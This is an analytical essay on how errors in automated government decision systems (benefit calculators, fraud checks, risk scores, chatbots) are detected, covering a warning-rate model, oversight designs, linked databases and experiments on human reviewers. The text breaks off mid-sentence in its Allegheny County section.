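# Detecting the unintended consequences of automated public policy, with and without human oversight

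## What counts as an unintended consequence, and what does detecting one involve?

Automated public policy is the use of software to apply a law or a departmental rule to individual people. For example, a program might calculate a pension, issue a speeding fine, or pick the claimant whose payments an agency will suspend. These are all cases of automated execution, in which software applies the policy to a case and produces either the decision or a step that in practice settles it. Governments have done this on a large scale for decades. According to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), computers in the Netherlands decided 77% of child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year, with officials deciding the rest.

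Automated systems are fast, and they spare people the whims of individual officials. But a fault in a program repeats in every case to which it applies (a common-cause error), whereas a tired clerk can get one case wrong and the next one right. The fault continues until someone notices it, works out what is happening and gets it stopped.

People recognised that policies can have unintended effects long before computers existed. The usual starting point is a 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert Merton, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton listed five causes: ignorance, error, an interest in the immediate result so strong that people ignore later effects, values that rule out considering further effects, and predictions that change the behaviour they predict. He noted that an unforeseen effect need not be bad. He also warned that intentions are hard to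 establish afterwards because people revise them, like a rider who is thrown from his horse and says he was simply dismounting. An agency whose software unintentionally cuts people's payments can likewise claim that the cut was part of the policy.

An unintended consequence is any effect of carrying out a policy that its makers did not aim at, whether it comes from a fault in the system or from the policy working as written. The term is a little wider than Merton's "unanticipated" because it includes effects that policymakers foresaw but did not aim at. For example, a department may go ahead with a fraud check knowing that it will catch some honest families.

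### Where unintended consequences come from

The most obvious source of unintended consequences is a rule that someone coded wrongly. The designers of the Dutch student-grant system had to choose one interpretation of the provisions on travel expenses in order to program them, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation (Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, 2002).

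Code that was correct when written can also become wrong when the law changes. Before April 2022, Australian officials had to reduce or cancel income support for job seekers who persistently missed compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. A law change that month let officials decide whether to do so, and required them to consider the person's circumstances first. Nobody updated the computer system to match. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system automatically cancelled 964 people's income support without anyone considering their circumstances.

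Unintended consequences can also come from wrong or mismatched data. In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, used Home Office travel records to look for people who drew Child Benefit while living abroad. It stopped payments to some families in Northern Ireland who had left for a holiday from Belfast and come home through Dublin. *'Deeply troubling'*, by The Detail, the news site that first exposed the problem, traces it to unconfirmed passenger bookings and incomplete border data. HMRC had also dropped the safeguard of checking travel records against claimants' tax data, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. The first rollout achieved much of its aim, saving an estimated £60 million from 23,794 enquiries, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). But it also suspended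 payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

A rule can match the law exactly, run on accurate data, and still harm people its makers never considered. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a program that denies benefits to anyone with more than six continuous months of unemployment. The condition looks neutral, but it may exclude women who have taken maternity leave.

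The last source of unintended consequences is how people respond to the policy. A worker may turn down extra shifts because she would lose a benefit if she earned another pound. A man whose claim is wrongly refused may assume the decision is final and drop it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask for a human review, even where they have a legal right to one.

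Some of these sources are easier to find than others. Wrong code, outdated code and wrong data all produce decisions that differ from what the law requires, and an auditor who works the case out by hand will see the difference. Decisions under the maternity-leave rule match the law, so someone has to argue that the rule's makers would not have wanted the result. The makers may reply that they intended it, like Merton's rider, who was thrown from his horse and said he was dismounting. The case of the man who dropped his claim is even harder to detect, because the agency has no record of him after the refusal.

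### Written rules and learned scores

The type of software also matters. In a rule-based system, such as a benefit calculator, people write out the conditions and the results. A statistical model scores cases using patterns found in past data. Rystrøm and colleagues cite state benefit platforms in the United States, such as Florida's ACCESS, as examples of hand-coded rules, and note that failures there typically came from rules that programmers had coded incorrectly or from policy distortions built into the software. Their example of a fairly readable statistical model is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which uses logistic regression on old child-welfare records to give a family a risk score from 1 to 20.

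Each case a benefit calculator handles usually has a right answer, so one wrong payment is evidence of a fault. A single risk score is harder to check, because a high risk is not a certainty. If a family gets a high score and the child never comes to harm, the score was not necessarily wrong. Showing that the model is at fault requires comparing many scores with many outcomes, and its past scores may have affected which outcomes were recorded (a feedback loop).

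Written rules can be hard to inspect. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that a person may be unable to follow thousands of intersecting rules. In the two Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, the decision rules had accumulated over so many years that even IT experts could not isolate them from the rest of the process.

Newer systems don't fully fit either description. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on a large language model, wrongly suggested to business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Anyone who knows the law can check an answer like that, as they could check a calculator's, but there is no written rule to correct.

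### From the counter to the screen to the system

Bovens and Zouridis gave the standard account of how people became less involved in handling cases. They sort large agencies into three kinds, according to whether human involvement in individual cases is full, partial or absent.

The Dutch student-grants department was once a street-level bureaucracy, one where officials deal with citizens directly and have real discretion. Its officials knew many of their students and sometimes called to ask how they were getting on. They also gave girls smaller grants, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes. One head of department, after seeing a student arrive by car, decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Full human involvement therefore also had unintended consequences, though they varied with the official.

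Mechanisation began in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s it had produced a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A new law confirmed the change in 1986. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. From the mid-1990s applicants began to enter their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. The result is a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff build, maintain and link the systems that process routine cases without human involvement.

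The handling of speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. A Dutch police officer used to stop the car and might let the driver off with a warning. If not, a prosecutor and then a judge could weigh the circumstances. After 1990, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency sent out a fixed fine. An official looked at the case only if the driver appealed, which few did. Under the old system, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might get a lower fine, but the new law no longer allowed this reduction and the agency had no means of making it.

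Bovens and Zouridis see benefits in automation. Software does not take into account whether someone arrived by car, and they cite research in which full support from an expert system made decisions legally sounder. But they worry that discretion has moved to the system's designers, who decide what a vague term in the law will mean for everyone, and whom neither parliament nor the courts were used to watching. Their account covers agencies that process thousands of routine cases under detailed law. They leave open how far it extends to teaching, nursing or policing.

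### Where people can stand

People can still occupy several positions around a system like this, and each gives a view of different cases.

In some systems, an official makes the decision and the software only informs it. Supervisors in Allegheny County, for example, formally have full discretion over which calls about a child to investigate, whatever score the software gives. In others, an official approves each case the software proposes, as the grants officers do. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A low rate can mean the system is good, or it can be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other available information contradicts it.

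Some officials see only exceptions. At the Dutch tax authority, fraud-risk rules set aside about a tenth of returns for manual handling. However thorough the officials who handle them are, they never see a return with an error that the rules do not cover. Other officials hear appeals, so they see only the cases of people who complained. The Dutch fines agency at first made complaining harder by leaving its telephone number off the penalty notice. The reversal rate, which is the share of re-examined or appealed decisions that officials change, therefore reflects who appeals as well as how often the system errs.

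In case review, a person examines an individual decision, before or after it takes effect, and can change it. Approving cases, handling exceptions and hearing appeals are all forms of case review. In institutional oversight, auditors, ombudsmen, courts, legislators or a dedicated body supervise the system as a whole. Auditors, for example, can ask for all the cases at once, even if they never meet a claimant.

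Lawmakers have put a good deal of trust in case review. Green collected 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, by which he means a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, often with a right to have a person review the decision afterwards. Fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven require that human involvement be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines the word precisely. Green would put more emphasis on institutional oversight, requiring an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it.

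### Six steps from a fault to a remedy

The process from fault to repair has six steps, whoever monitors the system. A wrong decision occurs, someone sees it, and someone recognises it as part of a pattern. A person with authority then accepts that the pattern is real, the faulty decisions stop, and the agency repairs the damage. The process can stall at any step.

Suppose a city pays working parents a supplement worth half their childcare costs. Ines, a hospital cleaner, pays a nursery €60 a week, or €260 a month, so the city owes her €130 a month. On 1 March, a new version of the software that calculates the supplement treats her weekly figure as a monthly one, and she gets €30. Another 4,000 parents who report their costs by the week lose about €100 each on the same day, and nobody knows that the payments are wrong.

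Ines sees that the payment is lower but assumes that the rules have changed. When she rings, the help desk reads her the figure on its screen. In May she objects in writing, and in June an appeals officer works out the claim by hand, sees that the decision was wrong and pays her what she is owed. That settles the matter for Ines, but the fault remains because the officer has corrected only her file and has no reason yet to suspect the software. A random audit, which checks cases drawn by chance regardless of the system's output, might have led someone to examine such a file in March.

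On the last day of August the same officer opens a ninth objection and recognises a pattern: all nine parents pay by the week. If the files had gone to nine different officers, perhaps no one would have noticed it. The officer's managers at first suspect that parents are filling in the form badly, and the head of the scheme does not accept that the software is at fault until the end of October. Programmers correct it in time for the 1 December payment.

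Repairing the harm comes next, and it will not be simple. The city can pay arrears, but it cannot easily make up for the nursery place that a parent gave up in the spring. It also has to trace any decisions that other agencies based on the wrong figures. Zouridis and colleagues found that in the Dutch systems a retracted decision could be impossible to delete, so staff could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate.

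Time to detection runs from the first wrong decision until someone recognises a systematic fault. In Ines's city, that is six months. Time to stop runs from that recognition until the faulty decisions cease, which takes another three months. Over nine wrong payments, the 4,000 parents together lose about €3.6 million, including €1.2 million after an official had recognised the fault.

Reporting only the nine-month total would obscure this. Another city might spot the same fault in one month and spend eight arguing about it. Random audits would do little for that city, which needs someone with the power to switch the calculation off. Ines's city would have gained most from looking sooner. The two delays can be separated in real cases too. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that quality checks had failed to identify the unlawful cancellations and, separately, that there was "significant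 delay" between identifying them and the decision to pause in July 2024. After that decision, another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a neighbouring provision, which the department did not pause until September. HMRC responded much faster, taking steps to improve its process within two to four weeks of problems emerging, according to the National Audit Office.

These figures are only as reliable as the dates used to calculate them, and agencies have some room in choosing those dates. If Ines's city dated its discovery from the day the head of the scheme accepted the fault, it could report that it had stopped the error within about a month, even though the appeals officer had known since August. Time to stop runs from the day someone first recognises the pattern, even if that person is a journalist or a welfare adviser and the agency is not yet listening.

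## Why does automation change how soon an error is seen?

An official who decides cases by hand reads the file and sometimes meets the claimant, so she may notice when the rules produce a result that makes no sense, even if checking the rules isn't her job. When software takes over her cases, that check ends unless the agency replaces it. But software can also record what it did and treat the same facts the same way every time, which makes a fault easier to prove and correct once somebody suspects it. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many wrong decisions reach a person who can recognise them, and on whether those decisions share a cause.

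### What goes with the caseworker

Arjan Widlak directs the Kafka Brigade, a Dutch foundation that studies bureaucratic failures. In a note to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2021), he wrote that an automated decision takes account only of facts that require no judgement, so the weighing of interests moves to the objection stage. In Ines's city, no official worked out her claim by hand until three months after the first wrong payment.

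Widlak also credits automation with treating an unpleasant applicant who turns up at five past five as promptly as everyone else. But this consistency can make a fault harder to spot. If two officials treat two neighbours differently, the neighbours can compare letters and ask why. If a program underpays both by the same formula, however, their letters match, and people tend to take that as a sign that the figures are right. An official who suspects a mistake and looks up ten similar cases will also find that they match.

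### What a program leaves behind

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, the American legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that software should be compared with government as it already works, not with a careful official who has plenty of time. Government already relies on what they call human algorithms, meaning officials' brains and the procedures by which groups decide, and these also fail and are far from transparent. Their *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022) lists the weaknesses: limited memory, fatigue, racial bias, and a tendency to favour information that confirms existing beliefs. Groups often exaggerate the biases their members share. In the United States, the outcome of a claim for disability benefits has differed markedly from one official to another.

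Some of these weaknesses make errors harder to detect. An official who has applied a rule for ten years and believes in it will find it hard to notice that the rule is wrong, and a team that values consensus may not welcome a colleague who points this out.

Coglianese and Lai also argue that once someone discovers an error, fixing a shared algorithm may be easier than retraining many officials. This is plausible, and almost obvious for a benefit calculator, since a programmer who corrects one line corrects every later case that uses it. It is less obvious for the statistical models that are their main subject, where a correction may require new data and testing. The argument concerns what happens after discovery, so it has little bearing on how long discovery takes.

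A program can make errors easier to discover by logging the facts it used, the version of the rules and the result. An investigator can then rerun Ines's claim, get the same €30, change the weekly fee to a monthly one and see the payment change. A query will find the other 4,000 parents who report their costs by the week. Nobody could have rerun or searched the decisions of the Dutch head of department who refused support to students with cars in this way, because he didn't have to record his reason. But if the agency has overwritten the old version of the software, or the data from the day of the decision, the investigator can't reproduce the result.

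For *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration*, Røhl (2023) interviewed 43 insiders in Danish public administration, who saw automation as both supporting and undermining good practice. Røhl concludes that an agency that automates its decisions can expect the risks to appear, but gets the benefits only if managers work for them. This conclusion rests on insiders' perceptions rather than measured errors, but it fits error detection well. Caseworkers stop looking at files on the day the system goes live, while the logs don't help anyone find errors until someone has the job of searching them.

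### How long until the first warning?

A simple model shows how much the loss of caseworkers can matter. Suppose an agency makes n decisions a day and a share p of them are wrong because of one fault. Each wrong decision has a chance d of producing a usable warning, which means that someone able to report it suspects the rule or the software and not just the individual file. There are np wrong decisions a day, so the agency gets npd warnings a day on average. The average wait is then:

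- for the first warning, 1/(npd) days
- for k warnings, k/(npd) days

In an example with illustrative figures, an agency makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 5% of them, or 50, wrong. If officials handle every case and spot the fault in one in ten of the wrong decisions, they produce five warnings a day. The first comes, on average, after a fifth of a day.

Because the five warnings go to different people, the agency may still be slow to recognize the problem. If it has 200 officials, each handles five cases a day and meets a wrong one every four days. An official who spots one in ten of these errors notices something odd once in 40 days, and will probably put it down to an unusual file. If she needs to see three such cases before she suspects the system, she will wait 120 days on average. By luck, one of the 200 will notice three in about 12 days, but she will then have to persuade people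 whose own experience gives them no reason to believe her. If all 200 report what they notice to one place, the third report arrives on the first day. The agency therefore gains little from officials noticing errors unless it also collects their reports.

Without the officials, complaints are the only source of warnings. If 5% of the people affected complain, and staff recognise 2% of those complaints as signs of a system fault, the chance that a wrong decision produces a warning falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. The agency then gets one warning every 20 days, after 1,000 wrong decisions. If it needs nine warnings to see a pattern, as the appeals officer did in Ines's city, it will take 180 days and make 9,000 wrong decisions in that time.

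These are averages, and the spread is wide. After 60 days there is still about a 5% chance that the complaints have produced no warning.

The model also shows that an agency makes 1/d wrong decisions on average before the first warning, whatever its size. A system that handles ten times as many cases gets its first warning in a tenth of the time, which looks faster if the agency measures in days, but it has harmed the same number of people by then. If staff take a fixed time to react, the larger system does more harm overall because it makes more wrong decisions during that time.

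Complaints take much longer to reveal a rare fault. If the fault affects one decision in 1,000 instead of one in 20, the agency makes one wrong decision a day, and the first warning comes after 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

### Shared faults and scattered ones

The figure of one in ten holds only if officials know enough to see the fault. If they all check decisions against the same manual, and the manual contains the mistake, they will find each decision correct and none of the 200 will spot the fault. The agency will again wait 20 days for a complaint, while also paying for a review of every case. Australia's jobseeker cancellations are a real example of a fault that staff and software shared.

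Adding a human reviewer helps errors get noticed sooner only if the reviewer has a source of knowledge that the system lacks, such as the text of the law, the claimant's account, or experience of how such cases normally end. A second official who has the same training and looks at the same screen adds much less than the word "oversight" suggests.

Automation can also reveal errors sooner. Suppose that each of the 200 officials has misread the rules in a different way and gets 5% of his cases wrong. The agency still makes 50 wrong decisions a day, but they come from 200 separate faults, each of which produces one wrong decision every four days. An official can't be expected to catch his own misreading. If complaints are the only check, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance as before, the first warning about any particular official takes an average of 4,000 days, or about 11 years. Even if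 supervisors review every decision and spot one in ten of the wrong ones, the first warning about him takes 40 days on average, compared with 20 for the automated agency, which relied on complaints alone.

A common-cause error does more harm than a single official's error, but all the evidence points to one fault, and one correction fixes it. Separate errors by different officials may never form a pattern that anyone could find, and a supervisor who corrects one official learns nothing about the others.

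The arithmetic best supports this part of Coglianese and Lai's case. An agency whose staff make many different mistakes may well find errors sooner after automating, even though fewer people look at each case. If the staff mostly got things right and were catching faults in the rules, automating will delay detection. An agency can't tell which situation it is in without measuring the errors its officials made before automation. If it waits until after automating to measure them, it will have only the surviving files to work from.

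### Quiet repairs

Officials who notice a bad rule do not always report it. Often they work around it by entering a different code, backdating a form, or telling the claimant which box to tick. *Workarounds to Mandated Data Practices* (2026) uses observation and focus groups to examine such practices in Canadian child-welfare and homelessness organisations, where much of the work now runs through digital systems.

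When an official works around a faulty rule, the claimant is protected, but the rule's makers lose evidence of the fault. In the example, officials spot five of the 50 wrong decisions each day. If they repair those five and tell nobody, five people a day get what the law gives them and 45 do not, and the rule's makers hear only from the few of the 45 who complain. If the officials instead let the five decisions stand and reported them, the agency would have five warnings by the evening, but five families would suffer the effects of a wrong decision. Fixing the case and reporting the rule is better than either, but it takes time, and an official who has broken procedure to help someone may prefer not to put it in writing.

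This complicates the comparison between people and software. When an agency automates a bad rule, the quiet repairs stop and all 50 wrong decisions reach claimants. Complaints rise because automation has made an existing fault more harmful and more visible, although the new system appears to have introduced it. Someone who counts detected errors before and after the change would correctly conclude that the officials had been more accurate than the rule they were applying. The count would not show how good they were at bringing the rule's fault to anyone's attention.

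### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The chances of noticing the fault are linked from one wrong decision to the next, although the model treats them as independent. An official who misses the fault on Monday because she does not know the law will miss it on Tuesday for the same reason. A detection rate of one in ten might mean that all 200 officials catch a tenth of the errors they handle, or that 20 of them catch every one and the other 180 catch none. In the second case, detection depends on where those 20 work, and if the affected cases go to another office, there will be no warnings. Complaints are linked in a similar way, since the complaint rate will be far below 5% if the fault falls mainly on people who don't speak the language.

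The rates at which staff and claimants report errors also change over time. One newspaper story can bring in hundreds of complaints in a week from people who had not realised that others had the same problem. Reports fall as staff and claimants get used to a wrong figure, and after a year they accept it as the normal amount.

The formula also leaves out the delay between a wrong decision and the warning about it. Ines took two months to object in writing, which is much longer than the 20 days in the example.

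Complaints about real errors arrive mixed with unfounded ones. The 50 wrong decisions produce two or three complaints a day. If 1% of the people who received a correct decision also complain, they add nine or ten more. About four in five complaints are then unfounded, and the staff who answer them will learn to assume that the claimant is mistaken. This is one reason staff might recognise as few as 2% of complaints as signs of a system fault.

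Most of these problems make real delays longer than the formula gives. The formula is best used to see which quantity matters, and d varies most between agencies.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

How much to rely on complaints is an old question in the study of government. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, asked why the United States Congress seemed to spend so little effort supervising federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of supervision. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency does, complain, and seek a remedy, and it steps in when somebody raises the alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms. Patrols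 are expensive and mostly inspect things that have gone right, while complaints lead straight to something that has upset a voter. What had looked like neglect was therefore a choice. (Congress does in fact carry out a good deal of oversight that no alarm prompted, so the preference is not absolute.)

A decade later, Lupia and McCubbins reworked the argument in *Learning from Oversight* (1994). In their model, how much legislators learn depends on how institutions are designed, including how hard it is to raise the alarm. In the warning model, this means that government partly chooses d. The Dutch fines agency, for example, lowered d by leaving the telephone number off the penalty notice.

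The case for alarms assumes that people know when they have been harmed. An industry group in Washington reads the regulations and employs lawyers, but a benefit claimant gets a letter with a figure in it. To complain usefully, she has to know that someone has made a decision about her, suspect it is wrong, and think objecting is worth the trouble. Ranchordas (2024) argues that administrative law has become invisible to the average citizen, partly because governments have closed their counters and replaced paper forms with online ones. People who cannot see how the law works may not contest decisions that go against them. Many never apply for benefits they are entitled to, so they never receive a refusal they could contest.

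Almost nobody reports errors that pay people too much. Most recipients will not notice, and the few who do have a reason to keep quiet. The agency may find out only years later, and then it will probably ask for the money back.

Patrols avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on the victim. If an auditor in the example checked ten randomly chosen decisions a day against the law itself, she would find a wrong one every two days on average, including overpayments and cases where the claimant suspected nothing. Automation changes the relative value of patrols and fire alarms because officials who handled every case were also patrolling informally. An agency that automates without adding patrols relies on fire alarms alone, often without having decided to.

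*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares publicly recorded AI failures between 2016 and 2024 with measures of how capable and digitalised each state is. It finds that failures are less publicly visible in more capable and digitalised states, even after allowing for the growth of AI there. Niu suggests that these states absorb failures internally, so fewer become open to political challenge. That may be right, but the same correlation would appear if these states made fewer mistakes, and a count of recorded incidents can't distinguish between the two explanations.

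### Errors that travel between databases

Increasingly, an agency makes a wrong decision because of a faulty rule or record held by another agency. *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018) examines how people lose access to services through the design of the Dutch civil registry, a central record on which other agencies rely. *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Peeters and Widlak, 2023) examines the Dutch daycare benefit scandal, in which the state wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud and cut off their benefits. It adds a fourth stage, the infrastructure, to Bovens and Zouridis's series of street, screen and system. At this stage, the thing to examine is the network of linked agencies.

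One Dutch case shows how slowly an error can come to light in such a network. A woman's car was stolen in 1998, but the vehicle register still listed her as its owner. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, two members of parliament, Alkaya and Van Dijk (2018), asked the government why the tax authority and the fines agency had pursued her for years, with fines and bailiffs, over road tax and car insurance. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that as far as anyone could trace, the vehicle authority first heard she no longer had the car when she wrote to it in May 2011. The authority ended the registration eleven days later. The MPs also asked why it had refused to backdate the change.

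The agency that held the wrong entry therefore corrected it in under two weeks, after other agencies had acted on it for 13 years. Those other agencies' software may have worked perfectly. The register listed her as the owner, so a demand for road tax was the right result from that data, and a check of the tax authority's own calculations would have found no error.

In a second case, a complaint reached the wrong part of the network. *Uitwerking Casus voor docenten* (2022), a set of teaching cases from ProDemos, describes a woman known as Mrs M., who received letters from the vehicle authority, the fines agency and the tax authority because her surname and fictitious date of birth matched a record. The Dutch National Ombudsman upheld her complaint. Each agency had looked for an error only in its own digital system, and they had sent her from one to another when they should have found a joint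 solution.

In the warning model, linking databases means that one wrong entry produces several wrong decisions, which gives its victim more occasions to complain, but the complaints go to different agencies. If the one recognisable complaint every 20 days in the example were spread over five agencies, each would see one every 100 days. Even 100 days is optimistic, because staff who check their own system and find it in order will recognise fewer than 2% of complaints.

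A correct entry can also cause this kind of trouble. Widlak told the Eerste Kamer that when one agency collects data for one purpose and another uses them for a different purpose, their definitions never match completely. His talk on the subject, *The Digital Cage* (2018), describes Esther, a model citizen who loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote, because she travels abroad too often for work. To find her case, someone would have to ask whether a rule about residence made sense for parking, since a search for incorrect data would miss it.

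The citizen is often the only person who sees all the consequences together, but it is hard for her to trace their cause. Widlak notes that decisions do not state which data they rest on, which organisation supplied the data or when. The citizen has to find the source herself, sometimes at her own expense, and getting the data often takes longer than the period for lodging an objection. The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, raised the same problem in advice published in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications. It warned that when a decision draws on data from several bodies, it may no longer be possible to establish whether the data were correct, yet the citizen has to show that there has been a mistake.

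Linking agencies' data also makes it harder to fix an error everywhere with one correction. Repairing a benefit calculator corrects every later payment it makes, but correcting an entry in a register may leave the old entry in other agencies' copies. Widlak says no one can assure a citizen that her data are now right everywhere, because nobody knows where all the data are or which organisations act on a change.

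## Do human reviewers catch a system's mistakes?

When an agency automates its decisions, it often keeps an official to check them. In the warning model, that official should raise d, the chance that a wrong decision produces a warning, but only if she can tell a wrong output from a right one and is prepared to overrule it. Researchers have tested reviewers in experiments, and a software fault in Pennsylvania allowed them to do so in a working child-protection service. The experimental results are mostly discouraging. The Pennsylvania results are better, although they offer less help in detecting faults than they first appear to.

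### When the chatbot is wrong

The experiment closest to benefit administration took place in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people apply for public benefits. These caseworkers advise applicants, but agency staff decide the claims. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, on topics where quality-control records show that state agencies often make errors. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%.

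Caseworkers working alone answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53–73% of the time, averaged 57%, and those with the most accurate averaged 76%. Even a mediocre chatbot helped, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers had gaps in their knowledge.

Caseworkers were less accurate with a wrong suggestion from the chatbot than on their own. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these right on their own, 73% with a right suggestion, and about 19% with a wrong one. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy from 75% to 30%, so caseworkers lost about three in five of the right answers they would otherwise have given. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

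The caseworkers also couldn't tell how good their chatbot was. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between their estimate of its accuracy and its real accuracy. They agreed with a bad chatbot about as often as with a good one, and those who had agreed often in the past were more likely to agree again. They also rejected a lot of good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got only 65% right.

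Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers, reports an average improvement of 40% in staff accuracy. Such a gain could easily mislead an agency, because some staff who used to know the right answer now give the chatbot's wrong one. If the chatbot makes the same mistake for everybody, they will all be wrong in the same way. The agency makes fewer scattered mistakes but becomes less likely to notice errors that share a cause.

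Real caseworkers may do better than this. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, no client was in the room, and 37% of participants failed an attention check, though real caseworkers get tired too.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, similarly found that trust in chatbots made participants more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants who said they were familiar with the subject also did worse when the chatbot was wrong, so a reviewer's confidence in her knowledge of the field is poor evidence that she will catch an error.

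### Automation bias and selective adherence

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two ways automation bias can make a reviewer miss errors. She may fail to act because the system raised no alert (an omission error), or she may act on an alert that other evidence contradicts (a commission error). People also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, where they ignore a system after seeing it make a mistake, even where it is more accurate than they are.

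Researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks where someone could in principle know the answer, such as diagnosing a fault in a cockpit, and algorithm aversion mostly in tasks that involve predicting what people will do. A benefit calculation is more like the first kind of task and a fraud-risk score is more like the second, so an agency's staff may trust the calculation too much and the score too little.

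Reviewers can also follow a system's advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it doesn't, which is called selective adherence. In a 2023 paper, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They found no automation bias in any of them, as participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. In the third, whose participants were civil servants, the researchers found no selective adherence. They suggest that the then-recent childcare benefit scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the effect may not last.

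Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran experiments in which people made predictions with the help of a risk score. Green reports that the scores could make people's predictions more accurate, but that people were bad at judging the scores' quality. When they departed from a score, they were usually wrong to do so, and they showed racial bias in how they used the scores. In later experiments with simulated decisions, risk scores led people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, without realising it. This matters when a reviewer is supposed to consider what the score leaves out. A judge, for example, has to consider more than the chance that a defendant will miss his trial.

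The largest of these experiments tested whether reviewers would stop a system from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers trained models on the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" ones left both out.

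In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair model and a third had advice from the generic model. The researchers told the last group that the model took account of gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

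The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals overrode it in line with their own preferences. Germans and Italians generally preferred people of their own nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that summarised the work, concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

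That conclusion is fair, but the experiment is weaker evidence about whether reviewers can spot errors, because the researchers had already told the deciders about the problem. The deciders also earned money according to how well their chosen applicant performed, so they may have recognised the discrimination and accepted it to get a better prediction. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An agency that wants reviewers to reject discriminatory advice may therefore have to tell them to do so and make sure they aren't penalised for it.

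### A child-abuse hotline with a faulty score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline the Family Screening Tool, the risk score from 1 to 20 described earlier. A call worker hears an allegation of abuse or neglect and decides whether to send an investigator. If any child in the case scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the screen marked the investigation as "mandatory". The worker could then decide against investigating only with a supervisor's approval.

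Some of the scores were wrong because the live database queries returned zeros for values that were not zero, such as a family's past dealings with the authorities. The model was therefore scoring some families on an incomplete history. Most of the displayed scores were the same as the correct ones or close to them, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had done. They used 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those in which the worker had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse.

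Workers clearly paid attention to the tool. They sent about 45% of cases for investigation before and after they began using it, probably because the county investigates as many as it can afford to, but they chose different cases. Among families whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They were also less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those that the fault had wrongly put in that group. They were better at spotting a score that was too low than one that was too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with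 correct ones.

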